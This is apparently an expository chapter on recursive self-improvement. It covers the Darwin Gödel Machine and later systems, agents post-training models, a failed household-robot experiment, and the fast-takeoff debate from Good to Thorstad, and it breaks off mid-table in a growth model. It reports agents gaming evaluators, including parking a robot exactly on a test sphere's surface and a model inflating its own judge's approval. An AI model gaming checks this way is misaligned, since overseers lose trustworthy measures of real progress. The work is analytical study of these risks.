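According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one could build a workable Gödel machine until language models could write and run code. The new systems no longer require proof that a change is an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead try each change and measure the result, because even a seemingly useful change, such as giving a program that fixes software an extra testing tool, can help in one setup and confuse the program in another.

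Their system improves coding *agents*. An agent is a language model together with a surrounding program, the *scaffold*, which gives the model instructions and tools and feeds the results back to it. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the scaffold and leaves the model alone. It starts with one agent that has a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files, and it then repeats four steps:

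1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and existing offspring lower it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its code to make a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. (The second benchmark uses smaller numbers.)
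4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in software projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which consists of programming tasks in several languages. They also tested the best agents with other models and on the benchmark that had not guided the agents' evolution.

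| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |

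The new features were sensible and conventional. Agents could now view part of a file instead of all of it, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score, much as some of the mutations that led to EQU in Avida were harmful at first.

The full system outperformed two control versions that each lacked part of its design. In the first, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the modifications, and scores rose early and then levelled off. In the second, the search kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a single bad change hampered everything after it.

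People wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the system could not change them. The model and the benchmark also stayed fixed. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced an agent comparable to the best open-source agent designed by people, but worse than the best proprietary ones.

### Has the improver improved?

The first control experiment suggests that better coding agents also make better modifications, which would make this a small case of recursive self-improvement. But the experiment compares two whole runs, which also diverged in every other way. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, recommend a more direct comparison called the *swap test*. Researchers would give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then compare the agents they produce. The improver has improved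 if its late version produces better agents.

Few researchers have compared an earlier and a later improvement procedure from the same start with the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improvement procedure, 23 report some related comparison, but only four report this one. Only 22% of the 90 checked the results of two or more reruns of the whole process, so a lucky run is hard to rule out for most of them.

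Luck can inflate the result even within one run, because the search keeps the highest score. Suppose 80 agents each have an even chance of solving any task. If each attempts 50 tasks, the best of them will score about 67% on average, and a researcher who reported that score would be claiming a 17-point gain where there was none. Researchers can avoid this error by testing the winner on tasks that were not used to select it, but only 60% of the 90 studies did so.

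The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains shrank in this way. Scores rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. Most of the gain was real, however. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, which would be very unlikely if it had only learned the quirks of its own test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also cite studies of ImageNet, an image benchmark, and Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, in which reusing test data caused less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts.

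### Evolving the improver and the evaluator

Later systems in this line made more of the process changeable or measured it differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a team at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, chooses parents by how well they and all their descendants perform together. It favours an agent that solves 40% of its tasks alone and 50% together with its descendants over one that solves 45% alone but 30% with its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same team's theorem that, under certain assumptions, a search using the exact value of this measure could do what a Gödel machine does. A real search has only a noisy estimate from the descendants produced so far.

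*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses a different weakness. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on self-modification being a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at modifying itself, but one that gets better at reviewing papers might not. A hyperagent therefore combines the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications in one program, and can rewrite both. Being able to rewrite the improvement procedure doesn't guarantee that it gets better.

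In both of these systems the evaluator stays fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets it evolve too. The search is divided into periods. During each period, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents, while rival evaluators evolve and the system tests them on examples that people have already judged. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the old evaluator if it scored higher on this test, and the system deletes all scores that depended on the old one. If every estimated test score is within two percentage points of the true value, a replacement can be at most four points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

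The evaluators can therefore change, but fixed human judgements decide between them. These judgements play the role of Turing's constitution, one level above the evaluators. Without them, an evaluator could be promoted just for giving inflated scores to the agents that evolved alongside it.

The results were strongest where the agents also had tests to pass. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, an agent that evolved alongside a code reviewer solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved by a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Both agents used the model GPT-6 Astra at low effort.

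The results for writing scientific papers are harder to interpret. No benchmark can score a new paper directly, so evolved reviewers guided the search. A panel of four AI reviewers then accepted 40.5% of the best writer's papers, against 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search. But one panel member accepted only 5% of the best writer's papers, while another accepted 86%. No human reviewer read any of the papers, so the higher acceptance rate may mean that the papers were better or just that they were better suited to AI reviewers.

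Such reviewers appear to be biased. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this gap by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions. However, equal acceptance rates are fair only if the papers are equally good, which nobody checked.

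In mathematics, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 and a pipeline designed by people averaged 4.07, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4. However, the evolved prover earned full marks less often. The two averages were almost the same when the researchers left their own evolved grader out of the panel.

### Gains from the scaffold

None of these searches changed the language model inside the agent. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a frozen model limits how far an agent can improve. An agent that starts at 20% on a test can gain at most 80 points in total, so its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. A better scaffold can make new solutions reachable and postpone the slowdown, but they assume, plausibly but without proof, that some tasks stay beyond the model whatever the scaffold. An agent that levels off near 100%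 on one test may still be improving at harder tasks.

Adding agents does not necessarily help. Choosing the best answer from several agents can't exceed the highest performance limit among them. Voting could, but only if the agents fail at different tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested 30 agents built on one family of models. On 23 of the 55 tasks, a majority of the agents failed, and on at least one task, all 30 failed.

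Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose measuring how much a scaffold can add by holding the model fixed and adding abilities to the scaffold one at a time, but they have not run this experiment. The Red Queen results give a partial answer. At low effort, the evolved scaffold solved 82.1% of the tasks and a simple scaffold solved 68.8%. At high effort, the scores were 85.7% and 83.0%. Most of the gain from the evolved scaffold could therefore also be achieved by letting the model think for longer.

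How much a scaffold helps also depends on the model using it. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench added about 40 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 10 with o3-mini, so it makes little sense to attribute a fixed share of the 59.5% to the scaffold.

### A-Evolve-Training

To improve beyond what a frozen model allows, a system has to change the model. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had AI agents post-train a 30-billion-parameter language model. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers use selected examples and rewards to improve abilities such as reasoning. It normally takes a team of researchers weeks.

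The system ran four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same training code. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much results vary by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change to the data or the training. Another agent then read a summary of the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round. The final model scored 0.86 in a public logic-puzzle competition. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system's entry ranked 8th of about 4,000.

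An earlier design gave each agent a speciality, such as data or evaluation, and had it pass unfinished work to the next, as a human team might. It failed because uncontrolled differences accumulated until nobody could tell which change had caused which result. Researchers can repeat a small model's run many times to average out the noise, but here every repeat required another full training run.

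The system's internal test score was also misleading. In the later rounds, it reached a record 0.93 to 0.94, and the score on equation puzzles rose as high as 0.82 after a long period at about 0.65, but the competition score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The system then stopped trying to raise the internal score and looked for changes that might lower it while improving the competition score.

Shi and colleagues count this as a discovery because the system changed what it treated as evidence. The response is impressive, but people had already given the planning agent permanent instructions, which it could read but not edit, to treat the competition score as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The system therefore found out that its proxy had failed without having to work out what the proxy was for.

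The competition score is also less independent than it looks, because the system checked it after every round and used it to choose its next experiments. The experiment automated a step of AI research, but the newly trained model did not take over the work of the agents that had trained it. The system also trained models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but there are no human results to compare them with.

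### 123 rounds in a kitchen

The clearest failure comes from robotics. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes 123 rounds in which AI agents tried to improve the software of a simulated household robot. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents watched the robot fail, wrote new skills or installed other AI models, and kept changes that passed a series of simulated tests. They continued to accept changes throughout, but the robot never completed the task.

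The agents did well at first. The condiments started out of view, and the evaluator correctly reported this. The agents then requested a model for choosing where to look, found a fault in the planner they received, and built a working search skill. But the robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't identify which one was "the top shelf". The agents had no way to change what those models could recognize, so they wrote geometric rules in code instead. The skill for finding regions grew to about three thousand lines with 33 adjustable thresholds, and it worked from only some viewpoints.

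Some changes exploited the evaluator. One test counted the robot as close enough to reach an object if the robot was inside a certain sphere, and the agents learned to park it exactly on the sphere's surface. People had to repair the testing system about twice for every agent change that was accepted.

Wang also explains why real improvements to single skills did not add up. If a task has *m* steps, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the chance of completing step *j* after all the earlier ones have succeeded, then

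chance of completing the task = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × ... × *p<sub>m</sub>*

With 15 steps at 90% each, the product is only 21%. If one step never works, the product is zero, however good the others are. The robot also rarely reached the later steps, so the agents had little evidence for improving them.

Wang concludes that the agents rarely limited progress. For a change to help, the failure report must give the true cause, the agent must be able to change something that would fix it, and the test must be able to detect the benefit. Software usually meets these conditions with almost no extra effort, but robots don't. This was one long experiment with no control group, so it doesn't prove that stronger agents would have failed too. But in the last 21 rounds, attempts in three of the four fridge scenes always failed at finding the top shelf, and new models that might have helped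 went unused.

Testing a change on the whole task seems to help a program judge whether the change is an improvement. *ReSkill* (2026) describes a system that ran each proposed change as part of the complete task before adopting it. Average success on ten manipulation tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2%, but this was measured on the same layouts the system had used during development. In one task that involved storing tools, every check on the separate steps had passed in 24 of the last 26 failures.

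### Which feedback to trust

In their survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues rank types of feedback by reliability, with formal proof checkers highest, tests and trained judges in the middle, and a system's evaluation of its own work lowest. Each type can let a useless change through in a different way.

| Feedback | What a pass shows | How a useless change can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The change meets the stated goal if the axioms are true | The goal or an axiom is wrong |
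| Tests | The change worked in the cases tried | It was lucky, or it exploits a gap in the tests |
| A trained judge | The judge prefers the result | It appeals to the judge's biases |
| The system's own opinion | The system finds the result convincing | The error that produced it also hides it |

The survey finds that the systems with the strongest demonstrated improvement generally use the feedback near the top, which is why coding and mathematics have improved most. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mention a system at the other end, where a model trained against its own judge. The judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, but the share that was correct stayed the same.

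Reliable feedback also has to be fast, because most improvements are small. Distinguishing an agent that solves 52% of tasks from one that solves 50%, with reasonable confidence, takes about 5,000 test tasks for each agent. This is easy if a task takes a second of computing time. If it takes a day in a laboratory, researchers will have to accept changes on much weaker evidence, and they will keep more bad ones.

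### Why choosing a problem is harder to score

All this feedback measures how well a system does a given task. The survey treats deciding what is worth evaluating as a separate problem, which the ranking does not address. For example, a perfect proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving.

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that lasting self-improvement requires agents to judge their own abilities, decide what to learn next, and learn from how well that worked. They found that existing systems mostly leave these decisions to fixed procedures that people designed. Newer systems make a few of these decisions themselves, though people still set the final goals. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a training loop that changes its benchmarks when progress stalls, because a flat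 score may mean either that the model has stopped improving or that the benchmark no longer detects improvement. A-Evolve-Training changed its own intermediate target.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its descendants. A system might learn to choose problems better in a similar way, by judging each choice by everything that later came of it. Scoring by descendants works for coding agents because a search can produce and test dozens of descendants in one run. But a research group that spends five years on one question gets a single result and never finds out what it would have discovered by working on another.

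## Why expect a fast takeoff, and why doubt it?

A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability in months or less. The main reason to expect one is that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine good enough at design could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of such ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip people. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, described this process of machines building better machines and called the result an "explosion".

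### Good's argument

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that such a machine could design even better ones, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later writers quote him without this condition, which is the only part of the passage about what the machine will do rather than how capable it will become.

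Good also guessed, without giving a calculation, that anyone who could build a human-level machine could probably make it ultraintelligent for twice the price. He was replying to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person because the usual method of making people is easier.

Good's argument has a gap because he compares the machine with one person at a time. Thousands of people work together to design a modern computer, using tools and knowledge that others left them, so a machine could be better than every individual engineer and still be worse at designing machines than the industry that built it. Its owners could make up the difference by running many copies, and the pace of improvement would then depend on how many copies they could afford and how well the copies worked together. Good's passage also gives no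 reason to think that each new machine would be much better than the last, or that it would arrive quickly.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers fills in some of the missing steps with three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that will soon lead to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as a system as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

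He bases the second premise on how people are likely to build human-level AI. If they use machine learning, they can probably go beyond human level by improving the algorithm or training for longer. Improving some other methods would not produce greater intelligence. Parents can't have cleverer children by getting better at reproduction, and a more accurate simulation of an average brain would still think like an average brain.

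The third premise relies on an induction over generations. The first system that is more intelligent than its designers, AI<sub>1</sub>, can therefore design something better than they could, AI<sub>2</sub>, which can design AI<sub>3</sub>, and so on. The whole argument depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system.

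Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, intelligence will have grown more than a hundredfold. Now suppose the gain starts at 10% but halves with each generation. Even infinitely many generations would then add only about 21%. Both sequences begin with the same 10% gain, so we could not tell from the first generation which one we were in.

Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He contrasts Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This is weak support, since he chose Turing knowing what Turing had achieved, and Turing built on the work of other mathematicians. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the thesis.

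The conclusion also assumes that nothing stops the systems from using their abilities. Chalmers considers wars and shortages of energy or money, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build such systems, or the systems might not be motivated to create successors. Good had already mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would then lose its own job. He answered that the machine could improve itself gradually instead.

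None of this says how long a generation takes. Chalmers treats speed as a separate argument, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made in 1985 and Yudkowsky repeated in 1996. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are programs running on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

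After four years, the speed would be infinite. That is physically impossible, but Chalmers thinks the process could still far exceed human speed before it stopped. Yudkowsky later gave up this argument from hardware trends and developed a different one.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated fast takeoff at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could go from unremarkable to far superhuman in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought this very unlikely.

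Part of Yudkowsky's case was that programs have advantages over brains even without being cleverer. Yampolskiy lists many of these, including *serial depth*, the number of steps that can follow one another in a single thought. Neurons are so slow that a brain can take only about a hundred steps in a row when making a quick judgement, while a chip can take billions in the same time. Programs are also easy to copy, and they can edit their own code far more easily than anyone can edit a brain.

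How much speed contributes to a takeoff depends heavily on how quickly hardware improves. Hall (2007) calculated in *Self-improving AI* that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on equally expensive hardware would run 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks and could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But this assumes that speed doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, the program will be only 32 times as fast, and a lifetime's work will take more than a year.

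Yudkowsky put more weight on recursion. Evolution improved brains, and brains then improved tools and science, but scientists never used what they learned to redesign the brain. An AI system that could rewrite its own design would be the first to apply its discoveries to the system that made them. He therefore thought past economic growth was a poor guide to what would happen next.

Yudkowsky's evidence that the gains would be large came from human evolution. In about six million years, evolution made an ape's brain about three times as large while keeping much the same parts, and the resulting humans went to the Moon. To show the contrast with chimpanzees, Hall puts their number at about 100,000, which is how many babies people have in about eight hours. Yudkowsky argued that if a modest change to a brain can make that much difference, returns to better design were not diminishing at the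 human level.

Hanson replied that most progress comes from many small innovations made in many places. A firm that finds a better method gains a temporary advantage, until rivals copy it, buy it or discover it themselves. He expected AI to improve the same way, by slowly accumulating useful tools and knowledge, and saw no reason why one small team should outgrow everyone else combined. He attributed much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to culture, because knowledge accumulated across generations once our ancestors could pass on what they learned.

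Hanson accepted that growth could speed up enormously. In *Economics of the Singularity*, also from 2008, he estimated that the shift from foraging to farming made the economy grow about 250 times as fast, and the shift from farming to industry about 60 times. Another shift of similar size would cut the time the world economy takes to double from roughly 15 years to a few weeks or months. So the two men disagreed less about the pace of growth than about whether it would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

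Hanson's explanation of the chimpanzee comparison seems only partly right. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn physics, so some change in the brain must have come first. But that change let people use each other's discoveries, and its effects were slow to appear. People with brains like ours have lived as foragers for most of their existence. The comparison is good evidence that a small change in design can eventually have huge effects, but not that those effects arrive in weeks.

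### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI would probably transform the world quickly but without a sudden jump. He reasoned that before anyone builds a system that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. That system will already be worth a lot of money, so many companies will use it, invest in it and try to build a slightly better one. When the excellent system arrives, the world will already be changing fast, and rival systems will be only a little worse.

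He also gave a testable definition, by which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Christiano pointed out that a slow takeoff implies larger effects from AI in the years before superintelligence, because the weaker systems matter too.

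His answer to the chimpanzee comparison is the best in the debate. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology. When the ability to accumulate knowledge began to help with survival and reproduction, large improvements were available because there had been no earlier selection for them. Engineers have been trying to make AI useful all along, so they are less likely to miss such a large improvement.

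Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have little effect until they cross a threshold. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, dies out if each fission causes slightly less than one more on average, and grows if it causes slightly more. He also doubted that world output would give a warning, since regulation and habit could keep AI from affecting most industries until it was already very capable. This is a fair criticism of Christiano's measure but a weaker one of his main argument, because competing companies can still improve their systems step by step while the rest of the economy lags behind.

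### Harder ideas and slow steps

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may reach human level and questions only the growth in intelligence that is supposed to follow. To show how strong the growth claim is, he begins by noting that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2% a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two. Many advocates expect faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

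Forecasters have wrongly extrapolated this kind of growth before. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and the growth rate was rising for much of that time. A 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion. He concludes that a claim of sustained explosive growth needs very strong evidence.

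His first specific objection is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chips kept improving at about the same rate from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 sustaining that rate took eighteen times as much research.

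The best reply is that AI would also supply more research. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. Suppose AI research gets harder at the same rate, and each doubling of ability also doubles the amount of research AI systems can do. The next doubling would then take only 57% as long, despite needing 14% more research. If each doubling of ability added only 10% to the research, the next would take about 4% longer, and progress would slow down. Harder ideas can therefore prevent a takeoff or merely weaken it, depending on a ratio that researchers call the returns to research, or *r*.

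According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, his second objection is that even one bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, because a process can't run faster than its slowest part. In the sum that came to four years, suppose the first doubling takes 18 months of thinking and 6 months of making and testing chips. Faster researchers halve the thinking time with each doubling, but the chip work still takes 6 months. The doublings then take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and the time per doubling approaches 6 months instead of zero.

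In this example, the bottleneck prevents an explosion, but progress is still four times as fast as before. Researchers could also look for improvements that avoid the slow step, such as better software for existing chips. But software research needs experiments, and if these use most of the available computing power, additional researchers will mostly be waiting to run theirs.

Thorstad's third objection is that physical constraints may slow progress. He notes that many forecasters expected Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, to end during the 2020s, and that most of the others thought it already had. Hall, by contrast, argued in 2007 that people had wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law so often since the 1970s that the burden of proof was on those still predicting it. The brain shows that much more efficient hardware than today's is possible, but new kinds of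 hardware need new factories, which usually take years to build. Physical constraints are therefore a better argument against a takeoff in months than against superintelligence.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against the hypothesis he chose to attack, in which growth continues until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He thinks weaker economic claims deserve serious consideration. For example, if AI made research ten times faster for three years, it would produce thirty years of progress, and progress could then slow for the reasons he gives.

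### The bootstrap fallacy

Some AI researchers call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the *bootstrap fallacy*, because every self-improving program has stopped at a disappointing level. Hall's examples are AM and Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and 1980s.

AM looked for interesting ideas in mathematics by storing each concept as a short program and making small changes to it. This worked well at first, and AM arrived at ideas such as prime numbers. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed this early success to AM's programming language, in which elementary mathematical ideas correspond to very short programs, so a small change to one often produces another sensible idea. As the concepts became more complicated, small changes mostly produced nonsense. Eurisko could also change the rules of thumb that guided its own search, but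 its progress also stalled.

A self-optimising compiler soon stops improving because it never finds new kinds of optimisation. Yampolskiy compares it to other feedback processes that settle into a stable state. Anyone who claims that self-reference alone leads to explosive improvement has to explain why the compiler stops improving. A system that does research differs from the compiler because it can run experiments and discover new methods.

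Hall adds two more arguments for the fallacy. Chimpanzees are intelligent, but they will never build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee. And any fast learner relies on assumptions that limit what it can learn. He nevertheless rejects the fallacy as a general rule, because by the same reasoning evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. His main counterexample is the scientific community. An individual scientist can hold a wrong idea for life, but others try different ideas, and Hall sees no upper limit on what they can learn together. If people can build one machine with the ability of a scientist, they can build a community of them.

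This reply leaves unlimited improvement possible but makes a very fast takeoff less likely. Hall thinks feedback would need a community of AI researchers, each as capable as a human scientist. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was so poorly developed. That expectation has failed. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged. One of Hall's reasons for expecting a delay is therefore much weaker, although writing code is only part of AI research.

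### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that intelligence is an ability to deal with particular circumstances, not a quantity in the brain that an engineer could turn up. This ability develops through a body, an upbringing and a culture, so a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long. Most of what people can do also depends on books, machines and institutions that no individual could have created. On this view, civilisation designs AI, so a single cleverer machine would be a small addition to it.

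Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself. Scientists invent better instruments and computers, which help them do more science, and the number of scientists has grown greatly. Yet by his estimate, progress has been roughly steady rather than explosive.

Yudkowsky replied that people who evolved as foragers have learned to fly aircraft and split atoms, even though no mind suits every environment, as the octopus example shows. He argued that a machine would likewise only have to be better than we are at the tasks that matter in this world. A new AI system could also read our books and use our machines, rather than having to create its own civilisation.

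Part of Chollet's argument still holds despite this reply. If a system's abilities depend on its tools and feedback, making its program cleverer will help only until those become the limit. Wang's household robot is a small example, since the agents kept writing new code but could not make the robot's vision models recognise the top shelf. How serious such bottlenecks are will vary from one kind of work to another. Chollet's example of science is ambiguous in the same way as Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips. Adding human scientists did not make each scientist think faster, so we can't use the record to predict what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

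### What would more intelligence be good for?

Another objection accepts that machines may think vastly more than we do and denies that it would help them much. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) treats intelligence as the ability to predict the future and plan for it. In many systems, tiny differences at the start grow until they change everything, which mathematicians call chaos. The paper gives a simple example, in which each second an object moves to a new position that depends on the old one:

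new position = (old position)<sup>2</sup> − 1.9

If the object starts at exactly 0.5 metres, it moves to −1.65, and we can calculate its position forever. But if the starting measurement is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast becomes useless after about 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends that to only 74 seconds, or about four more seconds for each extra decimal digit. For similar reasons, according to the paper, nobody will ever forecast local weather more than about 16 days ahead, however intelligent they are.

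The paper also reports an experiment with the chess program Stockfish, using 100 half-finished games. It measured how often the program, after searches of different sizes, chose one of the three best moves found by a search of about 17 billion positions. Larger searches helped a great deal at first, but the program was as likely to choose one of those moves after examining 8 million positions as after examining a billion.

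The conclusion that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people does not follow from the mathematics of chaos, though the mathematics is correct. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, decisively beat Stockfish. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions but evaluated them more accurately. The paper's experiment measured how much one program gained from more search and used that program's own evaluations as the standard, so it could not detect a better way of thinking.

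Many useful tasks also don't require long forecasts. An engineer can't predict how a gust of wind will move an aircraft ten minutes from now, but an autopilot can correct for each gust as it comes. Small advantages can also decide a contest. According to the paper, a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. Chaos probably limits how far ahead any machine could foresee wars or stock prices, but it is much less of an obstacle to designing a faster program or a better battery, because one can test each design.

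### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

Some of these disagreements depend on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers admits that if his argument works for one scale, it will almost certainly fail for another. Suppose four generations of machines score 100, 200, 400 and 800 on some scale. If we take base-2 logarithms of those scores, each generation gains one point over the last, and the same machines seem to improve at a steady pace. Thorstad discusses the claim that the intelligence of AI systems has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, which amounts to doubling every two years. He asks what "intelligence" would have to mean for this claim to be both true and important.

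The dispute over Chollet's claim that there is no general intelligence is partly of this kind, and so is the dispute over defining intelligence as prediction. Chalmers suggests avoiding these disputes by talking about a specific ability, such as programming, that helps a system create systems with more of that ability. We can then ask whether other abilities we care about, such as doing science, rise along with it.

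That is a factual question, and the answer may differ between abilities. Salvaggio doubts that gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, will carry over to deciding which hypotheses to test or when to abandon a failing approach. Researchers can test this by giving AI systems whole research projects instead of problems with known answers.

Most of the dispute between Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano is also factual. We can observe whether improvements come in large jumps or small steps, how quickly competitors catch up, and whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Testing Thorstad's objections requires measuring how much more research each gain takes and how much of that research has to wait for experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published estimates in 2026 of how much AI is speeding up such work. The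 proportionality thesis is harder to test because it concerns systems far more capable than any that exist, and because gains that are about to shrink can at first look the same as gains that will continue.

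## Under what conditions would self-improvement speed up?

Chalmers's proportionality thesis and Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find can both be true. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research, *r*, and economists' growth models show how.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. At the tipping point, each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last but takes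 the same time, because there are also twice as many researchers to write them.

### The growth model

Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how many equally good AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can run. Let *R* be all the research done so far. The model assumes that

*S* = *R<sup>r</sup>*

where *r* is the returns to research, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If AI does all the research, the amount it adds each month is proportional to *S*.

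For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before. Twice as many researchers are available to do it. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives

next doubling time / last doubling time = 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>(1−*r*)/*r*</sup>

This factor is below 1 when *r* is above 1, so the doublings get shorter. When *r* is below 1, they get longer. Here are three cases that all start with a doubling time of 6 months:

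| *r* | Factor | First five doublings, in months | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 | 26 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
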